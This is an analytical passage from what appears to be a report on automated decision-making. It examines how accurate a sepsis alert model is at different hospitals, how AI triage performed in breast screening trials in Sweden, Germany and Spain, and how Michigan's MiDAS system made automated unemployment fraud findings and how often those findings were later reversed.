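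The model's reliability varied from hospital to hospital. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught as large a share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the lowest false alarm rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If the model had had MetroHealth's error rates with Oregon's patients, about half of the alerts would have been true.

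These figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model has no valid score for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there.

Part of the difference between sites comes from how ill their patients are. An earlier study of the first version, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In a ward full of very sick people, many patients without sepsis have the same abnormal readings as those with it.

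Easy cases probably explain some of it too, as they did for the conflict probe in air traffic control. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the new model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Emergency patients who went home accounted for 68% of the visits in the overall figure, and hardly any of them had sepsis. At MetroHealth, where the model did best, half of all visits lasted less than about five hours.

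A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 with the definition used for research, 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alerts for each definition, 11%, 7% and 6% of alerts were true, in the same order. They calculated that the model had a net benefit only where clinicians would act on a low risk of sepsis, because no threshold made more than half of the alerts true.

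It is less clear how much local training improves the model. The untuned copy that Tuttle and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the locally tuned copies. Running tuned and untuned copies on the same patients would settle the question, but none of these three studies did so.

### What a hospital can change

The threshold is the simplest setting to change, and one hospital may need several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best balance between hits and false alarms for all visits, but the best score for patients admitted from the emergency department was 18. Even at 18, more than a third of those admissions would have triggered an alert.

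Changing who receives an alert can make false alarms less disruptive without any change to the detector. A nurse or response team can screen out false alerts before they interrupt a doctor. One randomised trial in an emergency department sent warnings to pharmacists as well as to the treating clinicians, presumably because pharmacists can speed up antibiotic treatment. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* is the protocol for a trial on 45 wards in which each alert goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the nurse and a physician must acknowledge it. This makes an alert harder to overlook, but every false alarm takes up several people's time.

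Some hospitals replace the detector. The community hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* used a fixed rule before it adopted TREWS. The rule triggered a pop-up whenever a patient showed two general signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched from the first Epic model to the second, but more than 100 organisations still used the first in August 2025.

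Hospitals can also mute repeat alerts. A model that updates its score every 15 minutes can flag the same patient dozens of times, and Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for every true one when they judged predictions hour by hour instead of once per stay. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting repeats for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it wouldn't make them more accurate. If a patient triggers a false alarm on arrival and develops sepsis six hours later, muting would also hide the true alert. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, muting lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

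To choose among these settings, a hospital needs to know its own error rates. The cleanest way to measure them is to run the model silently before staff see its alerts. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months, after training the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. Small hospitals can't easily do the same. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in that time, so an estimate of their hit rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

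The accuracy of alerts is harder to measure once they are in use. The research definition counts a patient as septic only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, so a false alarm can be recorded as a correct one. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the four systems switched models, which is somewhat reassuring. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care and couldn't turn them off.

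## AI reading of screening mammograms

Hospitals want AI in breast screening mainly to reduce staff workload by identifying scans that need less human attention or none, whereas sepsis alerts add to that workload.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or two to women without symptoms. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* describes the usual European procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

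If the readers miss a cancer, it may appear before the next screening as an *interval cancer*, which generally has a worse prognosis. Recalling a healthy woman causes her anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. Reading mammograms also takes up the time of breast radiologists, and many countries are short of them. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 scans read a second time.

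Even a correct detection can do harm. Some cancers would never have made the woman ill, especially slow-growing *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment she did not need.

### Why dismissing scans is valuable and risky

Radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on healthy women. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, half of the women had standard screening without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists made 109,692 readings of these 52,872 women's scans and found 262 cancers, or one for about every 420 readings. Another 93 women had interval cancers, so the base rate was about 7 in 1,000. Software that could safely dismiss even half of the scans would save a lot of time.

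The low base rate also makes it easy to overrate such software. Suppose an AI clears 700 of every 1,000 women screened, and 99.9% of those it clears are cancer-free. It then misses 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened, about a tenth of the total. For it to miss only 2% of cancers, 99.98% of the women it clears would have to be cancer-free.

### The Swedish trial

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), at least one radiologist read every scan. An AI program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which the readers always saw. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which readers saw only after they had looked at the unmarked scan. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall these women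 unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The program failed to score the other 306 scans, which got standard reading.)

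The 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 85% of the detected cancers, so a second reader is far more useful for those scans than for the rest. The meta-analysis implies that a second reader raises detection by about a tenth. If that proportion holds at every score, second readings find one extra cancer per 160 scans at a score of 10, but only about one per 10,000 at lower scores. These estimates are rough, but a large error would not change the conclusion.

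The table below gives the results for the whole trial. The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
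| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. They recalled slightly more women overall, but almost the same number of healthy women (772, against 765 in the other group).

### What the trial tested

After each woman was scanned, the hospital's image software randomly assigned her scans to one of the two reading procedures. The women did not know which procedure was used, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. Because the trial compared whole procedures, it can't separate the effects of the triage, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%.

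The trial's main test was of *non-inferiority*, meaning whether the AI procedure kept any increase in interval cancers within a set margin, in this case 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure passed narrowly, since the top of that interval was just under the margin. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction that the AI achieved, but the data are also compatible with no reduction or a modest increase.

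For detection, recalls and hit rate, the researchers tested whether the groups differed, not whether the AI group was non-inferior. The differences in detection and hit rate were statistically significant. The difference in recalls was not, which doesn't prove that the recall rates are equal. In the earlier safety analysis, the researchers required only that the AI group's detection rate stay above 3 per 1,000, to guard against a serious failure early in the trial.

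The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, or cases of overdiagnosis. Earlier detection and overdiagnosis both raise the AI group's hit rate, but only earlier detection can help the woman.

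Hernström and colleagues report some evidence that the extra cancers were not simply overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, which makes them more likely to become dangerous. Results from later screening rounds would be better evidence, because earlier detection should reduce the number of cancers found in those rounds, whereas overdiagnosis should not.

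The trial also used only one reading centre, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and the only one with less than two years was not allowed to read alone. A programme with less experienced radiologists might lose more by giving up the second reader.

### Who decides what in the Swedish procedure

The level of automation in MASAI varies by decision. Radiographers still take the images. The AI analyses every scan, which is a high level of information automation, but the radiologist can see the whole image and check the analysis.

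The program chooses whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the radiologist sees the result, so this choice is at level 7 on the ten-level scale. People still make the recall decision. For most scans, the AI informs that decision with a score and perhaps some marks. For the top 1%, the standing instruction turns the AI's flag into a recommendation, which is level 4.

Radiologists could reject these recommendations, and usually did. They recalled 189 of the 490 women in the safety analysis whose scans had the extra-high-risk flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 women to the 861 whom radiologists recalled in the whole AI group, an increase of 35%. Some of the 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists missed, but these figures are still a good argument against automating recall with this detector, since a person can reject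 a false positive in a minute or so.

### The German safety net

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers scans of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, made by the company Vara, tagged 57% of scans as normal. For about 1.5% it prepared a *safety net*, an alert that appears only if the radiologist judges a highly suspicious scan unsuspicious. The alert shows the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

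In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. The second reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alerts, so Eisemann and colleagues' statement that radiologists would otherwise have missed them is probably too strong. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts radiologists rejected.

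The researchers did not assign women to the two groups at random. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers chose to use the AI software for it. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in that software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious scans. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to scans that had a similar chance of being in either group, given their tag and their readers.

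| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Both results met the study's non-inferiority margin of 10%. But the adjustment turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the conclusion about recalls depends heavily on the statistical model. Several checks of the model gave similar results. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which has a stake in the result.

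PRAIM adds evidence from many more radiologists and five makes of machine, but its larger number of women doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment. It also raises more concern about overdiagnosis, because more than half of the adjusted increase in detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

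### When the AI is wrong

Both studies measured the overall effect of an AI that was usually right, so they provide little evidence about what radiologists do when it is wrong. Laboratory experiments can test this directly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the correct grade about 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

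These figures overstate the danger in a real clinic. The researchers planted many wrong suggestions, no patient's health was at stake, and a wrong grade doesn't always change a patient's care. But the result shows that experience only partly protects radiologists. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, cites this result to question whether a person and an AI will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

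Wrong advice may affect decisions even when the radiologist has read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiologists in training graded breast images and separately chose how to manage each patient. Wrong AI estimates made their management choices significantly worse. Their grading also declined, but not significantly. In 19.4% of the cases that they graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI's error. Recall is also a management decision, so a screening programme can't assume that a radiologist who reads a mammogram correctly will make the right decision about recall.

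Some influence from the AI is desirable, though, and Lång and colleagues designed MASAI to use it. A radiologist who knows the base rate for each score should adjust her recall threshold accordingly. In the safety analysis, the odds of a detected cancer were about 400 times higher at a score of 10 than at scores of 1 to 7. If the score and her own reading were independent evidence, she should require about 400 times stronger evidence from the image to recall a woman with a low score than one with a score of 10. But they are not independent, because both come from the same image. A cancer that is too faint for the AI to detect probably looks faint to her as well, and a low score gives her a reason to ignore it.

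Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate in MASAI as a sign that the AI had not biased readers harmfully. That rate doesn't count cancers that radiologists dismissed because of a low score. The later result on interval cancers is more reassuring, but it is a total, so extra detections at high scores could offset extra misses at low ones. Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time if studies show it to be safe.

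The timing of advice may reduce this risk. PRAIM's safety net appears only after the radiologist has made a judgment, so it can't lead her to overlook a cancer she would otherwise have seen. But the "normal" tag is visible from the start. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading scans with that tag, compared with 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged scans may have been easier to read, but radiologists may also have been trusting the tag.

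### Letting the AI clear scans alone

If a radiologist spends only a few seconds on a scan that the AI considers normal, a programme could save that time too by not having her read it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports that researchers in Córdoba, Spain, first simulated this on 15,987 pairs of older scans. In the simulation, the AI classified the least suspicious scans as normal with no human reading, and automatically recalled women with highly suspicious scans whom radiologists had not recalled.

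Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested AI clearance of low-risk scans in the AITIC trial of 31,301 women, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. Each woman's scan went through standard double reading and, in parallel, a procedure in which the AI cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's registry entry, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, puts the cutoff at a Transpara score of 7. Because every woman still received the standard reading, the researchers could count the cancers that the AI would have cleared.

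The partly automated procedure cut the radiologists' workload by more than 60%. It also increased cancer detection by over 15% and recalls by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Elías-Cabot and her colleagues found that these increases came from ordinary mammograms, while both rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. One online summary of the trial adds that the procedure did not meet the standard for non-inferiority to double reading, but does not name the measure. The rise in recalls is the most likely reason.

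The higher detection rate must come from the AI's support on the scans that people still read, since a programme can't find more cancers by dismissing scans. The rate is therefore not an argument for clearing scans without a human reader. A designer should judge that step by comparing two procedures that use the same AI and differ only in whether a person reads the low-risk scans.

The Swedish and German results allow a rough estimate of how much reading work a programme would save, and how many cancers it would miss, if radiologists stopped reading low-risk scans. Radiologists read these scans in both studies, so the cancers they found in them are the ones the programme would miss.

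| | MASAI safety analysis, scores 1–7 | PRAIM, tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI would clear | 30,464 | 262,055 |
| Share of all scans | 76% | 57% |
| Human readings saved | 30,464 | 524,110 |
| Detected cancers the programme would lose | 6 | 45 |
| Share of all detected cancers | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Scans cleared per cancer lost | 5,077 | 5,823 |

In a programme that screens a million women, clearance would delay or prevent the detection of about 150 cancers at the Swedish rate and about 100 at the German rate. The Swedish figure is very uncertain because it is based on only six cancers, and the true number could easily be half or twice as large. It is also a lower bound on the number delayed or missed relative to double reading, since only one radiologist read each of these scans, knowing that the score was low. However, radiologists recalled some women in the trial because of a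 lump or other symptom the women had mentioned, and a programme could keep doing so whatever the AI's score.

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, the Swedish radiologists spent about 100 hours reading low-scoring scans for each cancer they found among them. Under the three-zone rule for referral, the AI should dismiss these scans if missing a cancer is less bad than doing about 5,000 readings.

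MASAI's non-inferiority margin, a 20% rise in interval cancers, provides one comparison. A rise that large would have meant about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. The AI procedure saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, so this would have been one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. AI clearance looks better, at one lost detection for every 5,000 readings. But a non-inferiority margin limits how much harm a trial may fail to rule out, and it is not an amount of harm that patients or doctors have agreed to accept.

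Clearance would also prevent false recalls. Radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose scans had the "normal" tag, and 45 of them had cancer, a ratio of 67 healthy women recalled for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version of the AI procedure in which nobody reads these scans. Recalls fell from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000 women, while cancer detection stayed at about 6.7 per 1,000. Clearance could therefore be the better choice even for a programme with plenty of radiologists, depending on how it weighs one delayed diagnosis against 67 needless recalls.

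### The case for keeping a human reader

Existing rules and recommendations mostly assume that people read every scan. European guidelines recommend double reading, and a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each scan in Germany's programme. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel supports AI-assisted reading in future screening and cites the final MASAI results. The panel does not endorse letting AI clear scans alone, which MASAI did not test. It also argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small and contained.

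Eisemann and colleagues want screening guidelines to include AI-supported reading urgently, and to define when it may replace human double reading after the risks, benefits and legal consequences have been assessed. Lång and colleagues consider leaving the final recall decision to a radiologist a practical way to meet existing legal requirements, and regard the legal position of an AI that reads alone as uncertain. A patient whose cancer was overlooked by a radiologist knows whose judgment to challenge, but if no one looked at the scan, responsibility could fall on the hospital, the manufacturer or whoever chose the AI's threshold.

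The 2000 framework gives no clear answer either. The risk of each dismissal is low if only one in 5,000 cleared scans contains a cancer, which would allow a high level of automation. But an error can be fatal, and no emergency requires a machine to act, because a radiologist can read the scan the next day. No operator is ready to take over after a wrong dismissal, so the woman's next chance of detection is a symptom or her next screening.

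A human reader of low-risk scans may also offer less protection than people expect. A radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year would find about one cancer. Staying vigilant for something that rare is hard, particularly when the screen shows a score that means cancer is probably absent. A programme might protect more women by having her read scans with intermediate scores instead. If a second reader increases detection by about a tenth there too, she would find one extra cancer per 2,200 scans scored 8 or 9, compared with one per 5,000 low-scoring scans.

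The best argument for keeping human readers is probably that they can reveal when the AI gets worse. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and a new machine or a different population could also change how often the AI labels a scan with cancer as normal. While radiologists read every scan, a rise in the cancers they find among scans the AI labelled normal can be a warning. Without those readings, the programme has to wait for interval cancers, which may take up to two years to appear.

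Randomly checking scans that the AI tagged as normal is a weak way to detect a rise in its miss rate. If radiologists had read only a random 5% of the scans that PRAIM's software tagged as normal, they would have read about 13,000 and found about two cancers. If the AI's miss rate had doubled, they would have found about four, a difference that could easily be chance. A programme could instead test each new version of the AI on stored scans from women whose later diagnoses are known. MASAI's researchers plan to keep their images for this purpose. Such a test includes many more cancers than a random sample, but it can't detect a fault in a mammography machine installed after the stored scans were taken.

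## Automated fraud findings in Michigan unemployment insurance

Michigan's unemployment agency had no record of which people it had wrongly accused of fraud. Many did not know they had been accused, and the agency took money from some who never objected. Cancer screening staff, by contrast, eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed because the women return as patients.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency pays weekly benefits to people who have lost their jobs, and it must detect people who claim benefits while working or break other rules. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better service, more accurate data and lower operating costs among the system's goals. The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the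 claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). From October 2013 to August 2015, the software's decisions included who had committed fraud.

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded. It did not learn from data, and a federal judge described it in December 2020 as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

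### From mismatched records to seized wages

That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, describes the process in detail:

1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen electronic mail and 14 days if she used paper.
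3. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS found that she had intentionally misled the agency. It made the same finding if she chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It issued two notices with the same title and form number, and a bill for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment, then had the state and federal governments divert her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages, meaning that it took part of her pay.

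MiDAS usually made its findings at night. One claimant's case moved from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Staff could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, and some cases reached an examiner. But examiners applied the same logic trees, which required them to find fraud whenever a claimant did not reply, so an employee's name in the file did not mean that anyone had weighed the evidence.

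The questionnaire made the procedure look somewhat like level 6 on the ten-level scale, at which the computer acts unless a person objects in time. But only the accused could object, and they might not know they had to. Unlike the previous form, the questionnaire carried no warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. The agency sent electronic questionnaires to online accounts that people had little reason to open once their benefits stopped. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the federal case, last collected benefits in June 2013. The agency posted her questionnaire in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later, with a penalty of $28,380 on $7,095 of benefits. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails.

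The evidence behind a flag could also be poor. When employers reported wages only by quarter, the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives her wages of $500 in every week, so each of her eight claims looks false. People commonly lose jobs partway through a quarter, so the rule could flag many honest claimants. In another plaintiff's case, the agency's notice listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

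Even an accurate flag showed only that two records disagreed. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS was not programmed to determine. The agency was treating mismatches as fraud, which works only if few of them are honest mistakes.

### What the reviews found

The agency later re-examined its findings in stages.

| Review | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
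| First review, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Interim report, May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final report, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final report, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the interim figures from its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93% rate has a weaker source. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, publicised it, and Michigan Building Trades' *State drops charges against falsely accused jobless benefits claimants* (2017) takes the number of cases from a news service. The agency's 2017 announcements confirm that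 it reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated cases in 2016, but do not repeat the rate.

The 93% and 85% reversal rates are compatible. If the first batch is part of the final 40,195 findings, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the remaining 17,768. The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers all the fully automated findings that nobody appealed.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals in the interim report, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that no one could prove. The agency had originally accepted a claimant's failure to respond as grounds for finding fraud, but in the review it cleared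 claimants if their employers failed to respond. That is a fair standard when the penalty can be four times the debt, but it means that the 85% figure measures how many findings lacked adequate evidence, not how many of the accused were honest.

The positive predictive value was about 15% for fully automated findings and 56% for the others. The reviews covered only people the agency had accused, so the hit rate and the amount of fraud MiDAS missed are unknown.

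### Comparing 85% with 44%

The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned cases to staff or computer at random and the two groups probably differed. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as also including contact with the claimant. Those files would have held more information regardless of who made the decision.

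Differences in the strength of the evidence could explain the entire gap in reversal rates. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers reverse 90% of findings with thin evidence and 20% of findings with good evidence, regardless of who made them. If 93% of the automated cases and 34% of the staff cases had thin evidence, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, matching the observed rates, even though staff involvement had made no difference.

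The reasons for reversal suggest that the fully automated cases did differ from those with staff involvement. The interim report, which covered only cases with staff involvement, attributed most reversals to the use of averaged wages. For the full review, the agency said that most of the claimants it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. If both statements are right, most of the fully automated findings were reversed for a different reason.

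But the comparison could understate how much investigators helped if the agency sent them its hardest cases. The review also left out every case that a claimant had appealed, and people who had spoken to an investigator may have been more likely to appeal.

Even the boundary between the groups is unclear. In the federal case, the software contractors maintained that examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. But some of those files recorded the decisive steps as automatic stage changes and showed an employee's name only beside the opening of the case. A count of "staff involvement" may therefore include cases in which an employee only opened the file.

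Randomly assigning flagged cases to be handled with or without staff, then reviewing them all the same way, would have measured the effect of staff involvement. The figures still show that staff involvement was not enough to prevent errors, since 44% of the findings involving staff also failed. The 2000 framework relies on a human step to catch errors, but an examiner who must apply the computer's rules can catch very few.

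### What appeals can and cannot measure

Appeals were a poor measure of how often Michigan's fraud findings were wrong, because many wrongly accused people did not appeal. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. If the agency had counted every other finding as correct, it would have estimated its error rate at 7% or less. But according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency later reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed, which is 65% of all the cases.

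Many people did not appeal because they learned of the finding too late. The notices mentioned the 30-day limit but not the right to file late for a good reason. A lawyer interviewed in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* said that some people took more than a year to discover what had happened, and that the agency was still contesting their requests to reopen their cases.

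Appeals can also exaggerate the error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the agency pointed out that they often present facts at the hearing that it had never seen. The agency reported that judges reversed or modified 41% of all its decisions in the year to September 2016. An earlier state audit found that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that did not involve fraud (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). Neither figure separates out automated fraud findings, so neither could have revealed the 85% error rate.

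Appeals are more useful as a warning than as a measure of the error rate. The same audit showed a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped issuing automated findings. A sudden rise like that justifies an investigation.

The agency could have measured the error rate with a small sample. If staff had properly investigated 100 randomly chosen findings in the first month, they would have estimated an error rate of 85% to within about 7 percentage points. A second sample, of claims that MiDAS had not flagged, would have given some idea of how much fraud it missed.

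### Costs outside the agency's accounts

The agency had reason to automate, because undetected fraud takes money from the fund that pays benefits and investigations take examiners' time. If an examiner needs half an hour per finding (a guess), automation saved about 20,000 hours on the 40,195 findings, worth about $1 million at $50 an hour. The saving was temporary, because staff had to review all of those findings later.

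Claimants suffered most of the harm from false alarms. Besides penalties and interest, some lost tax refunds or part of their wages. The state also brought criminal charges against 186 people, then dropped the charges in July 2017. Three of the five plaintiffs in the federal case filed for bankruptcy, but the agency could ask the court to preserve debt from a fraud finding. The district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes how staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files for the attorney general's office but had no procedure for checking whether a finding was valid. The collections unit did not check either, so an initial error could pass through several offices uncorrected. When claimants called the collections unit to question a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

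The rule for the cheapest threshold shows what happens when a designer leaves such costs out. Suppose that a missed fraud loses the full amount of the benefits, B, and that a wrong finding costs the claimant a penalty of 4B, even if she has to repay the benefits anyway. On those two costs alone, the agency should find fraud only when its probability is above

4B / (B + 4B) = 80%

If the agency ignores the claimant's loss, it counts the cost of a false alarm as zero, and its calculation would favor finding fraud however low the probability. Only about 15% of the fully automated findings held up.

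A false alarm could appear as a gain in the agency's accounts, because wrongly collected penalties were recorded as income like any others. Penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the legislature's fiscal agency, and Levin put it at about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from it that year to help balance the state budget. This doesn't prove that officials wrote the rules to raise money, but the accounts gave nobody a reason to look for errors.

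Wrongful fraud penalties are a loss to society as a whole, although an economist might object that they merely move money from one party to another. They can lead to late fees, legal costs, lost time and bankruptcies, and a dollar is worth more to someone without a job than to a state fund. Punishing an innocent person is also wrong in itself.

Average cash losses were smaller than the bills suggest, because the agency never collected much of what it demanded. In the interim report, the agency owed refunds in only 13% of reversals. The final refunds of $20.8 million come to about $470 per reversed finding, an average that includes people who lost nothing and people who lost thousands. In an interview with Michigan Public (2017), the claimants' lawyer called the refunds "a drop in the bucket". House Democrats complained that they did not cover late-payment penalties and court costs.

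### How the automated findings ended

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the record which director received this advice. Outside the agency, local reporters, claimants' lawyers and state auditors were pointing out problems by mid-2015. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had the automated fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

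Moffett-Massey continued to defend the automated fraud findings. In September 2015 an official at the U.S. Department of Labor wrote to her that a fraud finding requires a complete investigation and that an automated system is not allowed to make one. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November. The state agency reassigned her in January 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

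Michigan then changed its law to prohibit fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A federal settlement in February 2017 added conditions, which the agency set out in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Staff must investigate, employers' records must let the agency assign wages to particular weeks, and notices must go by post as well as email. The agency must also delay collection while an appeal is pending.

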